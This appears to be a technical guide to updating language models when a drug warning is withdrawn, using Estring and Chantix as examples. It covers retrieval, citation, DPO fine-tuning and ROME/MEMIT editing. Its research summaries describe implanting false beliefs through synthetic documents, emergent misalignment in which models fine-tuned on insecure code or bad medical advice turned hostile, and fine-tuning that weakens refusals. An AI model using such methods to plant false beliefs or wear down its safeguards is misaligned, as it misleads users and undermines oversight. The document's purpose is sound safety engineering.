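A developer could do this for drug labels, but a comparison shows only that the text has changed. If the sentence on breast cancer disappears from the box, the program has to check the rest of the label to tell whether the manufacturer moved or deleted it. The comparison also won't show whether the FDA asked for the change, or why. So the change record from the earlier step, with its link to the notice, should go into the store too. The program can then attach the record whenever someone asks about a product it covers, without relying on the search to find it.

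Without the notice, a model given the new Estring leaflet can wrongly add the dementia warning from memory, as if the leaflet were incomplete. The leaflet doesn't mention dementia, so nothing in it contradicts the warning.

### What to put in the prompt

Including the whole label in the prompt works poorly. The labels in FDARxBench average about 7,700 tokens and 46 passages. The models answered 53% of the single-fact questions correctly when given the full label, compared with 79% when given the right passage. Part of this gap may come from the grading, since the reference answers came from particular sections and a label often covers the same subject in several places.

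Retrieving too little text is also a problem. Rayeed and colleagues found that only 2.6% of the contraindications in their sample were in the section headed "Contraindications", and 22.9% were anywhere in the label. Most of the others in the label were in the boxed warning, warnings and precautions, and use in specific populations. For a question about a hormone product, a reasonable selection is those four sections and the class-level notice. If the label has no boxed warning, the program should add a line saying so, because the retrieved text alone doesn't show that a section is missing.

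Retrieval should leave out old versions unless the user asks about the past. *Task Matters* (2025) describes earlier findings that models tend to adopt the answer that more documents support, and to favour evidence that agrees with what they learned in training. Both tendencies favour a withdrawn caution, because more documents support it and the model has already learned it. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) also warns that conflicting guidelines in one prompt can mislead even the strongest models. An agent that keeps searching can create this conflict itself. The system that Guan and colleagues tested found the right guideline, then added web results that led it to a wrong answer.

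Each passage needs a heading with the product, the section, the revision date and the country. The country matters because, as Bergamaschi and colleagues point out, models trained mostly on American medical text may fall back on American conventions.

### How often models keep to their memory

Even with the right text in the prompt, a model may answer from memory. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured this with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. He asked each question alone, then again after a sentence giving a false answer, and counted how often the model adopted that answer. In another version, the model saw the sentence after giving its own answer in the same conversation.

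The difference was largest for the best-known third of the subjects:

| Model | Followed the text when it came first | Followed the text after answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% |

For obscure subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the supplied text about 95% of the time after they had already answered. The boxed warning on estrogen is well known, so models will probably stick to an earlier answer about it. This suggests retrieving the label before the model first answers. If the program fetches the label only after the model has told a user that Estring has a boxed warning and she has objected, the model is less likely to correct itself. Asking the question again in a new prompt that omits the earlier answer should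 help.

The instruction had an even larger effect than the order. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document in 6 to 12% of cases, while Llama followed it in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%.

So the leading models of mid-2026 rarely rejected a single clear document, but when they had already given a well-known answer, all but Gemini stuck to it more than a quarter of the time. Nobody appears to have published the same test on the models released since. A one-sentence claim about a film director is also much simpler than a drug label, and developers haven't trained models to be careful about that subject. A model that follows a label may still give an incomplete answer, since the models in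 ChronoEvo recognised far more revisions than they fully incorporated.

### When the supplied text is wrong

Models' readiness to follow a document becomes a weakness when the document is bad. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions with the trial reports needed to answer them, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, a household object or a poison. They gave these to nine models, which therefore saw trial results that seemed to show, for instance, benefits from heroin. None refused to answer, and they mostly reported the results at face value. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, each model's rate of choosing "uncertain" was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher than with the genuine treatment.

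The researchers asked what the given studies showed, so the models were partly following instructions. But a model that accepts trial evidence for a poison will certainly accept an Estring label from 2019, so the developer can't rely on the model to detect that the program has retrieved the wrong version.

The prompt could also tell the model to check the retrieved text against its own knowledge, but Pham Van and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed rule suits every system. They mention a search engine that in May 2024 repeated a forum joke as advice to put glue in pizza sauce. In their experiment, they asked the same questions with correct, wrong or incomplete facts in the prompt. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no points for declining to answer.

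If π is the share of retrieved texts that are right, the average score of any fixed rule is

score = π × (score on right texts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong texts)

With Qwen3.5, methods that followed the supplied text scored roughly 64 to 72 when the text was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. A method that scores 70 on right texts and −65 on wrong ones would average about 69 if 99% of the texts were right, and 2.5 if half were. If fewer than about 48% were right, it would do more harm than declining every question. A method that relies on memory loses less on wrong texts but gives up much of the benefit of right ones.

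For a well-kept store of official labels, π should be close to 1, and the model should follow the text. For an open web search on hormone therapy, π could be much lower. The developer can estimate it by checking a sample of logged passages by hand. Pham Van and Tran built a system that takes π as a setting and weighs the text against the model's own statements. It beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points, but the gains vanished when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. When a caution has been withdrawn, the model's memory is out of date, so using it to check the label would often bring the old warning back.

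The amount of disagreement between the supplied text and the model's memory isn't a useful warning sign either. When the supplied facts were wrong, Llama's measured disagreement with them was almost the same whether its own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). A new estrogen label that contradicts what the model learned in training may be a retrieval error or the correction the developer wanted.

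The instruction in the prompt can therefore be fairly simple. The model should take the product's current warnings from the dated label and the history of the change from the FDA notice. It should not add boxed warnings or contraindications from memory, and if the passages don't answer the question, it should state which label it checked. That last instruction needs testing, because Xiong and colleagues found that the leading models were very good at declining unanswerable questions but also declined too many answerable ones. DrugClaw did better. Among its refusals that the main grader could score, 91 to 97% were on questions where the source had no data.

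### Citing the text

A citation lets the user or a pharmacist check the answer, but only if it points to the right place. In FDARxBench, the best model scored 0.53 out of 1 for how well its cited passages matched the ones the question was based on. Some mismatches may be harmless, since another passage can support the same fact. DrugAudit uses a looser measure, which can count a citation as grounded if the quoted text shares as few as two significant words with the reference. An old boxed warning and a new label share many more words than that, so a quotation from the old warning could be counted as grounded.

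A useful citation names the product, the section and the revision date. A claim that the FDA withdrew something needs a separate citation to the notice. A simple program can check that the cited passage was in the prompt, belongs to the product in question and comes from the latest version. It can't determine whether the passage supports the sentence, so a person or a model grader has to check that. The error to look for is citing Estring's 2026 leaflet for a dementia warning it doesn't contain.

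Suppose a woman uses an estrogen-only patch whose label hasn't been updated yet. The answer would cite the current label for the boxed warning and give the label's date. It would then cite the FDA notice for the request to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box, and explain that the endometrial cancer warning is staying. Neither document records whether she still has her uterus, so the model has to ask.

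## Fine-tuning on the current advice

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the old warning can return whenever a search fails or a product has no search. Fine-tuning changes what the model answers from memory, but the developer can find out what it has learned only by testing it, not by inspecting the weights.

### Two training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a question and a good answer, and trains it to produce that answer. The training procedure tries to reduce a number called the loss. For a question x and an answer made up of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

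loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all T tokens. Suppose the question is "Does Estring have a boxed warning?" and the answer starts with "No". That token adds 2.3 to the total before averaging if the model gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

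This loss includes only the current answer. Making "No" more likely makes "Yes" less likely for that question, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. But no term in the loss penalizes the old warning in text that the dataset doesn't cover, such as a patient handout.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has this loss:

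loss = −average of log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the question.
- y_w is the preferred answer, which follows the current label.
- y_l is the rejected answer, which repeats the withdrawn caution.
- p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer.
- p_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before training.
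- β sets how much a given change in these probabilities counts.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The average covers all the pairs. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the current answer and cuts the outdated answer's to a quarter of its starting value, the loss falls to 0.59 when β is 0.1.

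Unlike supervised training, DPO directly penalizes the outdated answer. But its loss depends only on how likely the current answer is relative to the outdated one, so the loss can fall while the current answer becomes less likely, as long as the outdated answer's probability drops faster. The developer should therefore track the probability of the current answer as well as the loss.

Developers often use either loss with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. If developers keep the extra weights separate, they can easily remove them when the FDA changes a label again.

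### A small dataset for hormone therapy

The examples below would work with both methods. Supervised training uses only the current answers, while DPO also uses the rejected ones.

| Kind | Question | Current answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does Estring have a boxed warning? | No. The FDA approved a US label without one in February 2026. Women who have had a stroke, a blood clot or liver disease still shouldn't use it. | Yes, for uterine cancer, heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. |
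| Patient case | I'm 50 and healthy, with terrible hot flashes. I turned down a combined hormone pill because of the dementia warning. Should I reconsider? | It's worth discussing again. The FDA has asked companies to remove that warning, which came from women aged 65 to 79. Go over the remaining risks, including breast cancer, with your doctor. | No. Hormones carry the FDA's strongest warning about dementia. |
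| Contrast: patient | I've had breast cancer. Can I take estrogen tablets now that the warning is gone? | The warning has moved to another part of the label. Specialists still advise against these tablets after breast cancer, so ask your cancer team about alternatives. | Yes, the FDA has removed the breast cancer warning. |
| Contrast: product | Has Divigel lost its boxed warning? | Only part of it. The box still warns of endometrial cancer. | Yes, hormone therapy no longer has boxed warnings. |
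| Contrast: country | I live in Leeds. Does my estrogen ring still carry a warning? | The FDA's decision doesn't apply in Britain. Check the leaflet that came with your ring. | No, the FDA removed it. |
| Contrast: other drug | Can I skip the tuberculosis test before a TNF inhibitor? | No. That requirement hasn't changed. | Yes, the FDA no longer requires it. |

The contrast items keep the model from learning a shortcut. If a developer trained only on 200 pairs like the first two rows, the model could learn to prefer the answer with fewer warnings, which would be correct for every pair, without learning anything about Estring. With another 200 pairs in which the better answer keeps a warning, that rule is correct only half the time.

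A real dataset would need several hundred examples, including handouts and other open requests that don't mention the warning. The test questions should cover different situations from the training examples, because a model can answer a reworded training question from memory. Facts that will soon be out of date, such as which manufacturers are still waiting for approval, are better supplied through retrieval than through training.

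### Memorising the advice and using it

Early results were discouraging. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services on five of their models. After training, the models correctly answered an average of 37% of questions that required generalising from new information, and 19% of questions about updates to existing knowledge, including medical guidelines.

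Those models are long out of date, and later work got much better results using a commercial service. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations that treated a false claim as true. The models adopted the claims strongly, the largest model most of all. Better models may account for only part of the improvement, because the two studies used different facts and tests, and Slocum and colleagues also trained on many varied conversations about each claim.

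Fine-tuning can teach a model a piece of advice without teaching it when the advice applies. The clearest example is in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, which uses the ConflictMedQA benchmark (first released as DriftMedQA). The researchers took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. A language model then turned each current and outdated recommendation into 11 patient scenarios, one neutral and ten with an added complication, such as a patient who had diagnosed himself. The models being tested had to endorse or reject the advice in each of the 4,290 scenarios.

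Before fine-tuning, the models that endorsed current recommendations most often were poor at rejecting outdated ones. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. Its average of about 65% was the best of the seven models tested, but a model that endorsed everything would score 50%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, had the opposite problem. It rejected 80% of the outdated recommendations, but its average was no higher than about 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current ones.

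The researchers then trained three small models with DPO until they got every one of the 195 pairs right, and tested them on the scenarios. They also tried retrieval from a collection of the current recommendations. One of their measures was how often a model endorsed both versions of a recommendation, as a share of the pairs where it endorsed at least one:

| Model | Before | Retrieval only | DPO only | Both |
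|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 70% | 43% | 26% |
| Ministral-8B | 34% | 40% | Lower than before | 10% |

Llama had memorised all the advice, yet DPO alone barely reduced its contradictions of that advice in patient scenarios. Retrieval alone made them worse, although the search found the right recommendation 92% of the time. Combining DPO with retrieval gave the best results for all three models, so a developer who can fine-tune should probably keep retrieval as well.

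ConflictMedQA only partly tests whether models can stop applying withdrawn cautions, because its outdated advice is invented and the models had never read it in thousands of old documents. Its results show how well models distinguish correct advice from a plausible alternative. That is part of the problem with Estring, but the results don't show how hard it is to make a model drop a caution that leaflets repeated for 22 years.

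### Training on similar cases together

The way a developer presents the new advice also affects how well it carries over. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested this with cancer guidelines. The researchers showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, current recommendations from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network and asked whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the alternative it preferred and an explanation of the difference. They turned this material into four kinds of exercise, with 2,530 items of each kind, and trained a separate copy of the model on each.

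Three of the exercises (short answer, multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank) dealt with one patient at a time. In the fourth, extended matching, several patients shared one list of answers. For hormone therapy, the list might contain "no boxed warning", "boxed warning for endometrial cancer" and "should not use this product". The model would match these to a healthy woman prescribed Estring, a woman prescribed Divigel, and a woman prescribed Estring after a stroke.

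The researchers tested the models on 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, asking them to work out how far each tumour had progressed. They also used HealthBench Professional to check whether the models had become worse at answering other clinical questions.

| Qwen3-4B version | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
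| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Several options | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Retrieval, no training | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |

Every kind of training helped with the stage, but fill-in-the-blank exercises hardly improved the reasoning. An extended-matching item covers 2.7 patients on average, so the researchers also tested the other formats with enough extra items to match its number of patient decisions. The best of these other formats reached 63.4%, with 2.7 times as much training text. Extended matching also came first on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

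This supports putting the Estring and Divigel examples side by side in the training data, although cancer staging is very different from drug warnings. The cases most like a withdrawn caution are those where an earlier staging rule would give a different answer, and they made up only 2.5% of the test. Extended matching raised accuracy on these cases from 56% to 62%, or about three more correct answers out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. The retrieval result is also weak evidence against using retrieval for drug labels, because a label program can select the exact document instead of searching for three similar passages.

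The same paper contains a warning about old benchmarks, which can make a corrected model look worse. Only 43.8% of the answers in an earlier lung cancer test still agreed with the current guideline. The untrained model scored 32.7% on that test. All four trained versions scored lower, and the extended matching version scored lowest, at 23.2%.

### Stating the new rule or denying the old one

A training example can state the current position ("Estring's US label has no boxed warning") or deny the old one ("It is false that Estring carries a boxed warning for dementia"). People would take much the same message from both, but the two may have different effects on a model.

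Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents containing false claims. In one version, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the notice also identified which parts were false. The notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. When the researchers asked the models directly whether such a document was trustworthy, they easily recognised that it wasn't, but they didn't use this knowledge in training.

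A "myth versus fact" sheet that prints the old boxed warning in full and then labels it outdated could therefore reinforce the warning. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment put a notice above a long document that otherwise presented the claim as true, while a myth sheet rebuts the claim throughout. The model has also already learned the Estring warning, whereas the claims in the experiment were new to it.

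*Dense Clinical Contrasts* provides some evidence on the other side. Its exercises put the outdated advice next to the current recommendation and explained the difference, and the models still improved. But the researchers didn't train a version without the outdated advice, so it's unclear whether mentioning it helped.

It is probably safest to put the current rule in the answer and keep the old warning to a few words. The answer should still mention the withdrawal, because patients will ask what happened to the warning. For example, "In February 2026 the FDA approved a label for Estring without a boxed warning" mentions the withdrawal without listing the four dangers. The full text of the old warning is safer to include in DPO, where it appears only in the rejected answer, which training makes less likely relative to the answer with the current rule.

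The questions also need care because some assume the old warning still applies. Developers normally calculate the loss on the answer alone, so the model doesn't practise producing the question. Slocum and colleagues found that also training on the user's side of synthetic conversations made models adopt a claim more strongly. This would help if the questions state the new label correctly, but it would do harm if they repeat the old one.

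### How deep the change goes

A model might recite the new label and still reason from the old one. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by training models on 24 false claims, including that an FDA advisory committee had voted 12–0 in favour of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. They used false claims so they could tell what the training had added, but the method also works for true ones.

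For about $80 per claim, the researchers had a language model write about 40,000 short documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on all of it. They then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept asserting the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity looked the same for the claim as for facts it had learned normally.

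Plausible claims passed most of these tests. The models used them in indirect estimates, kept to them when told that their recent training had included something false, and defended them when another model pointed out contradictions. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up much less well. A drug label change is an ordinary event, so a claim about one should hold up more like the Relyvrio claim than the gravity claim. The developer can get some idea of whether fine-tuning will work by first measuring how likely the model rates the new statement, which predicted success fairly well.

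Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the model was asked about the claim directly, but much less well when it had to apply the claim elsewhere. This could explain why a model might correctly answer "Does Estring have a boxed warning?" and then put the old warning in a handout. More rewordings of the same question probably won't be enough to fix the handout, so the developer should add pharmacy notes, conversations and case reports. Documents attributed to well-known institutions worked no better than documents with no named source.

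Models usually adopted the belief after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a few hundred question-and-answer pairs may not change much beyond the questions they cover. But a few hundred answers are few enough for a physician to check, unlike 10,000 documents. Models trained on the documents also defended their claims with details invented in them, so an imaginary trial in a synthetic article about Estring could turn up in advice to a patient.

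Training the current advice in deeply becomes a disadvantage when guidance changes again, as it soon did for the GLP-1 drugs. A model that argues for what it learned in training will argue just as strongly for the 2026 Estring label if the FDA revises it in 2028.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a new training run for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, so that the model would accept whatever the tag contained. With 10,000 training facts, the model treated new facts of the same kind as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. This is the wrong goal for drug labels, because an answer counted as a success only if it didn't reveal that the fact came from the prompt,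 and patients need to see the source.

### Effects on everything else

The first side effect is that the model may bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. After training on the Relyvrio documents alone, Llama sometimes mentioned the drug in answers about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this. Starting each document with a fixed tag and leaving the tag out of the loss also helped, because it taught the model to raise the subject mainly after seeing the tag. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before. A model trained heavily on hormone labels might similarly bring up withdrawn warnings when someone asks about an unrelated drug, so the test set should include such questions.

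Training on synthetic documents can also make models worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names were real or fictional, including some the researchers had made up, such as "the Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact did worse at this, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. True documents might not have this effect, but the usual benchmarks would not reveal it if they did, and a medical model that accepts invented drug names is dangerous.

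Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards unrelated to the new facts. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, describe earlier findings that models refuse fewer harmful requests after training on medical, legal or financial text, even when the text is all harmless. A basic test may not reveal the damage. A medical version of Llama 2 still refused all 100 harmful requests in their basic test, and its weaknesses appeared only under tougher conditions.

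They propose a repair that needs no further training. It finds a pattern in the original model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, then adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen that pattern, mainly for harmful requests. In their tests, this restored much of the lost refusal behavior, and the model refused only slightly more acceptable requests than before. Anyone using this repair on a model fine-tuned on current drug advice should still check that the model will rewrite an old Estring handout without the boxed warning.

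### Accurate examples and careless ones

Training on bad advice can do much broader damage. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of the unrelated questions it was tested on. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, where up to 40% of a model's answers were misaligned.

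An answer that correctly leaves out a withdrawn warning isn't bad advice, and some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Betley and colleagues found that training on secure code didn't cause hostile behaviour, and neither did training on insecure code when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. The model apparently learned from the purpose of an answer as well as its content. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts*, the HealthBench Professional score was slightly higher after accurate training on cancer guidelines with the best format, though that benchmark wasn't designed to find hostile behaviour.

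None of these experiments trained a model to drop a real warning. A model that has not yet learned that the warning was withdrawn may associate "Estring has no boxed warning" with careless advisers. If broader misbehaviour comes from learning to imitate a careless adviser, even accurate examples could cause a little of it until the model learns the new fact. This is speculation, but the risk is easy to guard against. Answers read as careful if they give the date and the authority's decision and mention the exclusions still in force.

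The dataset should not reward brevity or reassurance in general, as it would if a developer took hundreds of medical answers and deleted their warnings. Some of those warnings are still correct, so the model would be training on bad medical advice, whatever the developer intended. Every deletion should correspond to an entry in the change record.

Before release, the developer should compare the original and fine-tuned models on the control questions about cautions that still stand, on harmful requests the model should refuse, and on open questions unrelated to medicine. If the Estring answers improve but the model starts telling women with a history of stroke that the ring is fine, the developer should first try adding more contrast items. If the model has become worse on questions unrelated to medicine, it is safer to discard the extra weights and give the original model the label through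 retrieval while looking for the fault in the data.

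## Editing the stored fact

Knowledge editing is meant to change only the fact a developer wants to correct, whereas fine-tuning can change far more. Editing requires direct access to the model, not just a chat window, so it suits companies that train their own models and people who run open ones.

Varenicline (Chantix) is a good test case because the FDA removed its boxed warning about mental health in 2016 but kept a warning elsewhere in the label.

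### How ROME changes one fact

Editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "Chantix has a boxed warning for mental health side effects", the subject is "Chantix", the relation is "has a boxed warning for" and the object is "mental health side effects". An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), the best-known method for editing a stored fact. The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a small early model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's numbers. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6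 percentage points on average. They then restored the original numbers for one token in one layer at a time. Restoring them in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the part of the layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Meng and colleagues therefore treat a middle layer's MLP as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and a value is a list that carries what the model recalls about it. A matrix W, which is part of the model's weights, turns keys into values. ROME changes W in three steps:

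1. Find the key, k\*. The program feeds the model about 50 short random texts that end in "Chantix" and averages the numbers at the last token of the name.
2. Find the new value, v\*. The program searches for the value that makes the model most likely to complete the prompt with the new object, while keeping its completions of "Chantix is a" close to what they were.
3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*.

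The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia text, so that the change disturbs other stored facts as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. "Rank-one" means the whole change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

The same algebra gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output moves by

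(v\* − Wk\*) × ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

If the fraction is 0 for Zyban, the edit does not affect Zyban. If it is 0.3, Zyban gets 30% of the change meant for Chantix. The key depends on the drug's name and hardly at all on the question, so the model also uses the new value when someone asks about the dose of Chantix. The only safeguard against this in step 2 is the prompt "Chantix is a".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of invented facts that contradict what the model has learned. After editing, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing.

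"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes ROME as a research tool. ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction, so a model edited to no longer associate Chantix with a boxed warning may still name Chantix when asked which drugs have one.

### MEMIT for many facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It calculates one change to W that fits all the new facts together:

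Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R holds the differences between the values the developer wants and the values W gives now, and C₀ stands for the keys already in use. Giving C₀ more weight protects old facts better but stores new ones less accurately. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J), so that no single layer changes much.

After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of paraphrases of them correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. After 10,000 consecutive edits with ROME, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

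MEMIT's list of edits can't give two different objects to the same subject and relation, which is awkward for drug labels. Estring's leaflet, for example, lists several conditions that rule out using the ring. A developer would have to combine them into one long object or invent a separate relation for each.

### A withdrawal has no new object

Both methods search for a value that makes a particular new answer likely. That works for changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. But the FDA removed the boxed warning from Chantix without replacing it, so "no longer carries a boxed warning" doesn't supply the new answer that the search in step 2 needs. The usual tests don't reveal this problem because, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, ROME takes a prompt and a new output, and CounterFact always supplies a false object as that output.

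The developer therefore has to rewrite the withdrawal as a positive statement. Two candidates for Chantix would be:

| Prompt | New object | What the edit leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The number of boxed warnings on the US label for Chantix is | zero | The warning outside the box, the advice to stop the drug if mood changes, and what the model believes about the size of the risk |
| Compared with what the FDA once suspected, the risk of mental health side effects from Chantix is | lower | Whether the label still has a boxed warning |

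After the first edit, a model could answer "zero" and still begin a patient handout with the old warning, because the edit trained it to complete one kind of sentence. It could also wrongly treat Chantix as free of psychiatric risk. After the second edit, it could correctly describe the risk as lower but still say that the drug has a boxed warning for it.

MEMIT could make both edits, since the relations differ. Neither edit covers the generic name "varenicline", which has its own key, or the reason for the FDA's decision. The developer can add more edits for these, but some parts of the change record don't fit the subject-relation-object format well. For example, "The risk is greater for people with current or past mental illness" includes a condition, and the format has no obvious place for one.

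Another option, called unlearning, is to make the old answer less likely without choosing a new one. The model still has to finish the sentence, and it could easily name a different danger. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, models generate plausible facts with no basis in evidence.

### Keeping a memory of edits

Some methods leave the weights alone and store the edits separately. This is close to ordinary retrieval, except that each entry holds a single fact. *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for medicine. Each entry has a key made from the subject and the relation ("Chantix, boxed warning") and a value made of a few artificial tokens that steer the model towards the new answer. For each question, the program finds the closest key and uses its entry only if that key is closer to the question than a learned reference point is.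 Otherwise, the model answers as it did before.

The reference point is there because many medical facts look alike. Given a question about which drug interacts with Clofedanol, an earlier method, RECIPE, fetched the entry for Camostat. Estring and the estradiol patches could cause the same confusion.

Xia and colleagues made 100 edits at once to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and got these results on MedVersa, a test covering 20 medical subjects:

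| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedREK | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| RECIPE | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |

On a second test, MedREK found the right entry for 99.7% of the edited questions, but the model answered only 78% of them correctly. So almost all the errors occurred because the model failed to use the fact correctly after MedREK had found it. The edits were deliberately false, such as replacing biotin with thiamine as the treatment for a vitamin-related disorder, and true updates might work better.

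A memory entry still needs an object, so it doesn't solve the problem with withdrawals. But a developer can delete or replace an entry without changing the model, which is useful when a regulator revises a label twice in a year.

### Hidden facts and superficial edits

A model that gives the new answer may still store the old one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing which facts had been changed. They edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, then trained one mask to reverse 3,000 different edits by setting some of the edited weights to zero. They then tested the mask on edits not used in training, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT.

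The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer, usually under 10%. They reversed 82 to 90% of the training edits and 68 to 82% of the unseen ones, meaning that the model again rated the original object above the new one. Since the masks contained nothing about the unseen facts, the original answers must still have been in the models.

Holmov and colleagues found that an edit adds a very strong signal, which the later layers pick up instead of the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, the answer's average probability was 0.045 for original facts and 0.87 for facts edited with ROME. When the researchers kept the mask in place while making new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

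No patient will apply a mask by accident, but an ordinary question can also bring back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, give the example of a model edited to name the current US president. It answered correctly until the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", and then it went back to Biden. They call this superficial editing. These are some of their results for Llama-3-8B:

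| Method | Reverted after a question naming the old answer | Reverted after an encyclopedia summary of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38% | 55% |
| MEMIT | 37% | 53% |
| AlphaEdit | 35% | 73% |

AlphaEdit, a later method, limits its changes to directions that the model's existing facts make little use of. The researchers built the test from cases that had shown this weakness, so the percentages are not general failure rates. They also found that unlearned models can recover information they were supposed to have lost, and traced both problems to a few components in the later layers.

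People ask about withdrawn warnings with questions that assume the warning still applies, such as "Doesn't Chantix have a black box warning about suicide?" This is another reason to test with such questions. The tests should also include conversations in which the old warning came up earlier.

Both studies used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and tested them mostly on invented facts. The removal of the Chantix boxed warning is real and dates from 2016, so a current model's training data probably mentions it, and an edit that agrees with some of the training text may hold better than one that contradicts all of it. A model should still be able to explain what the label used to contain, so the old fact's survival is a problem only because the developer can't control when the model uses it.

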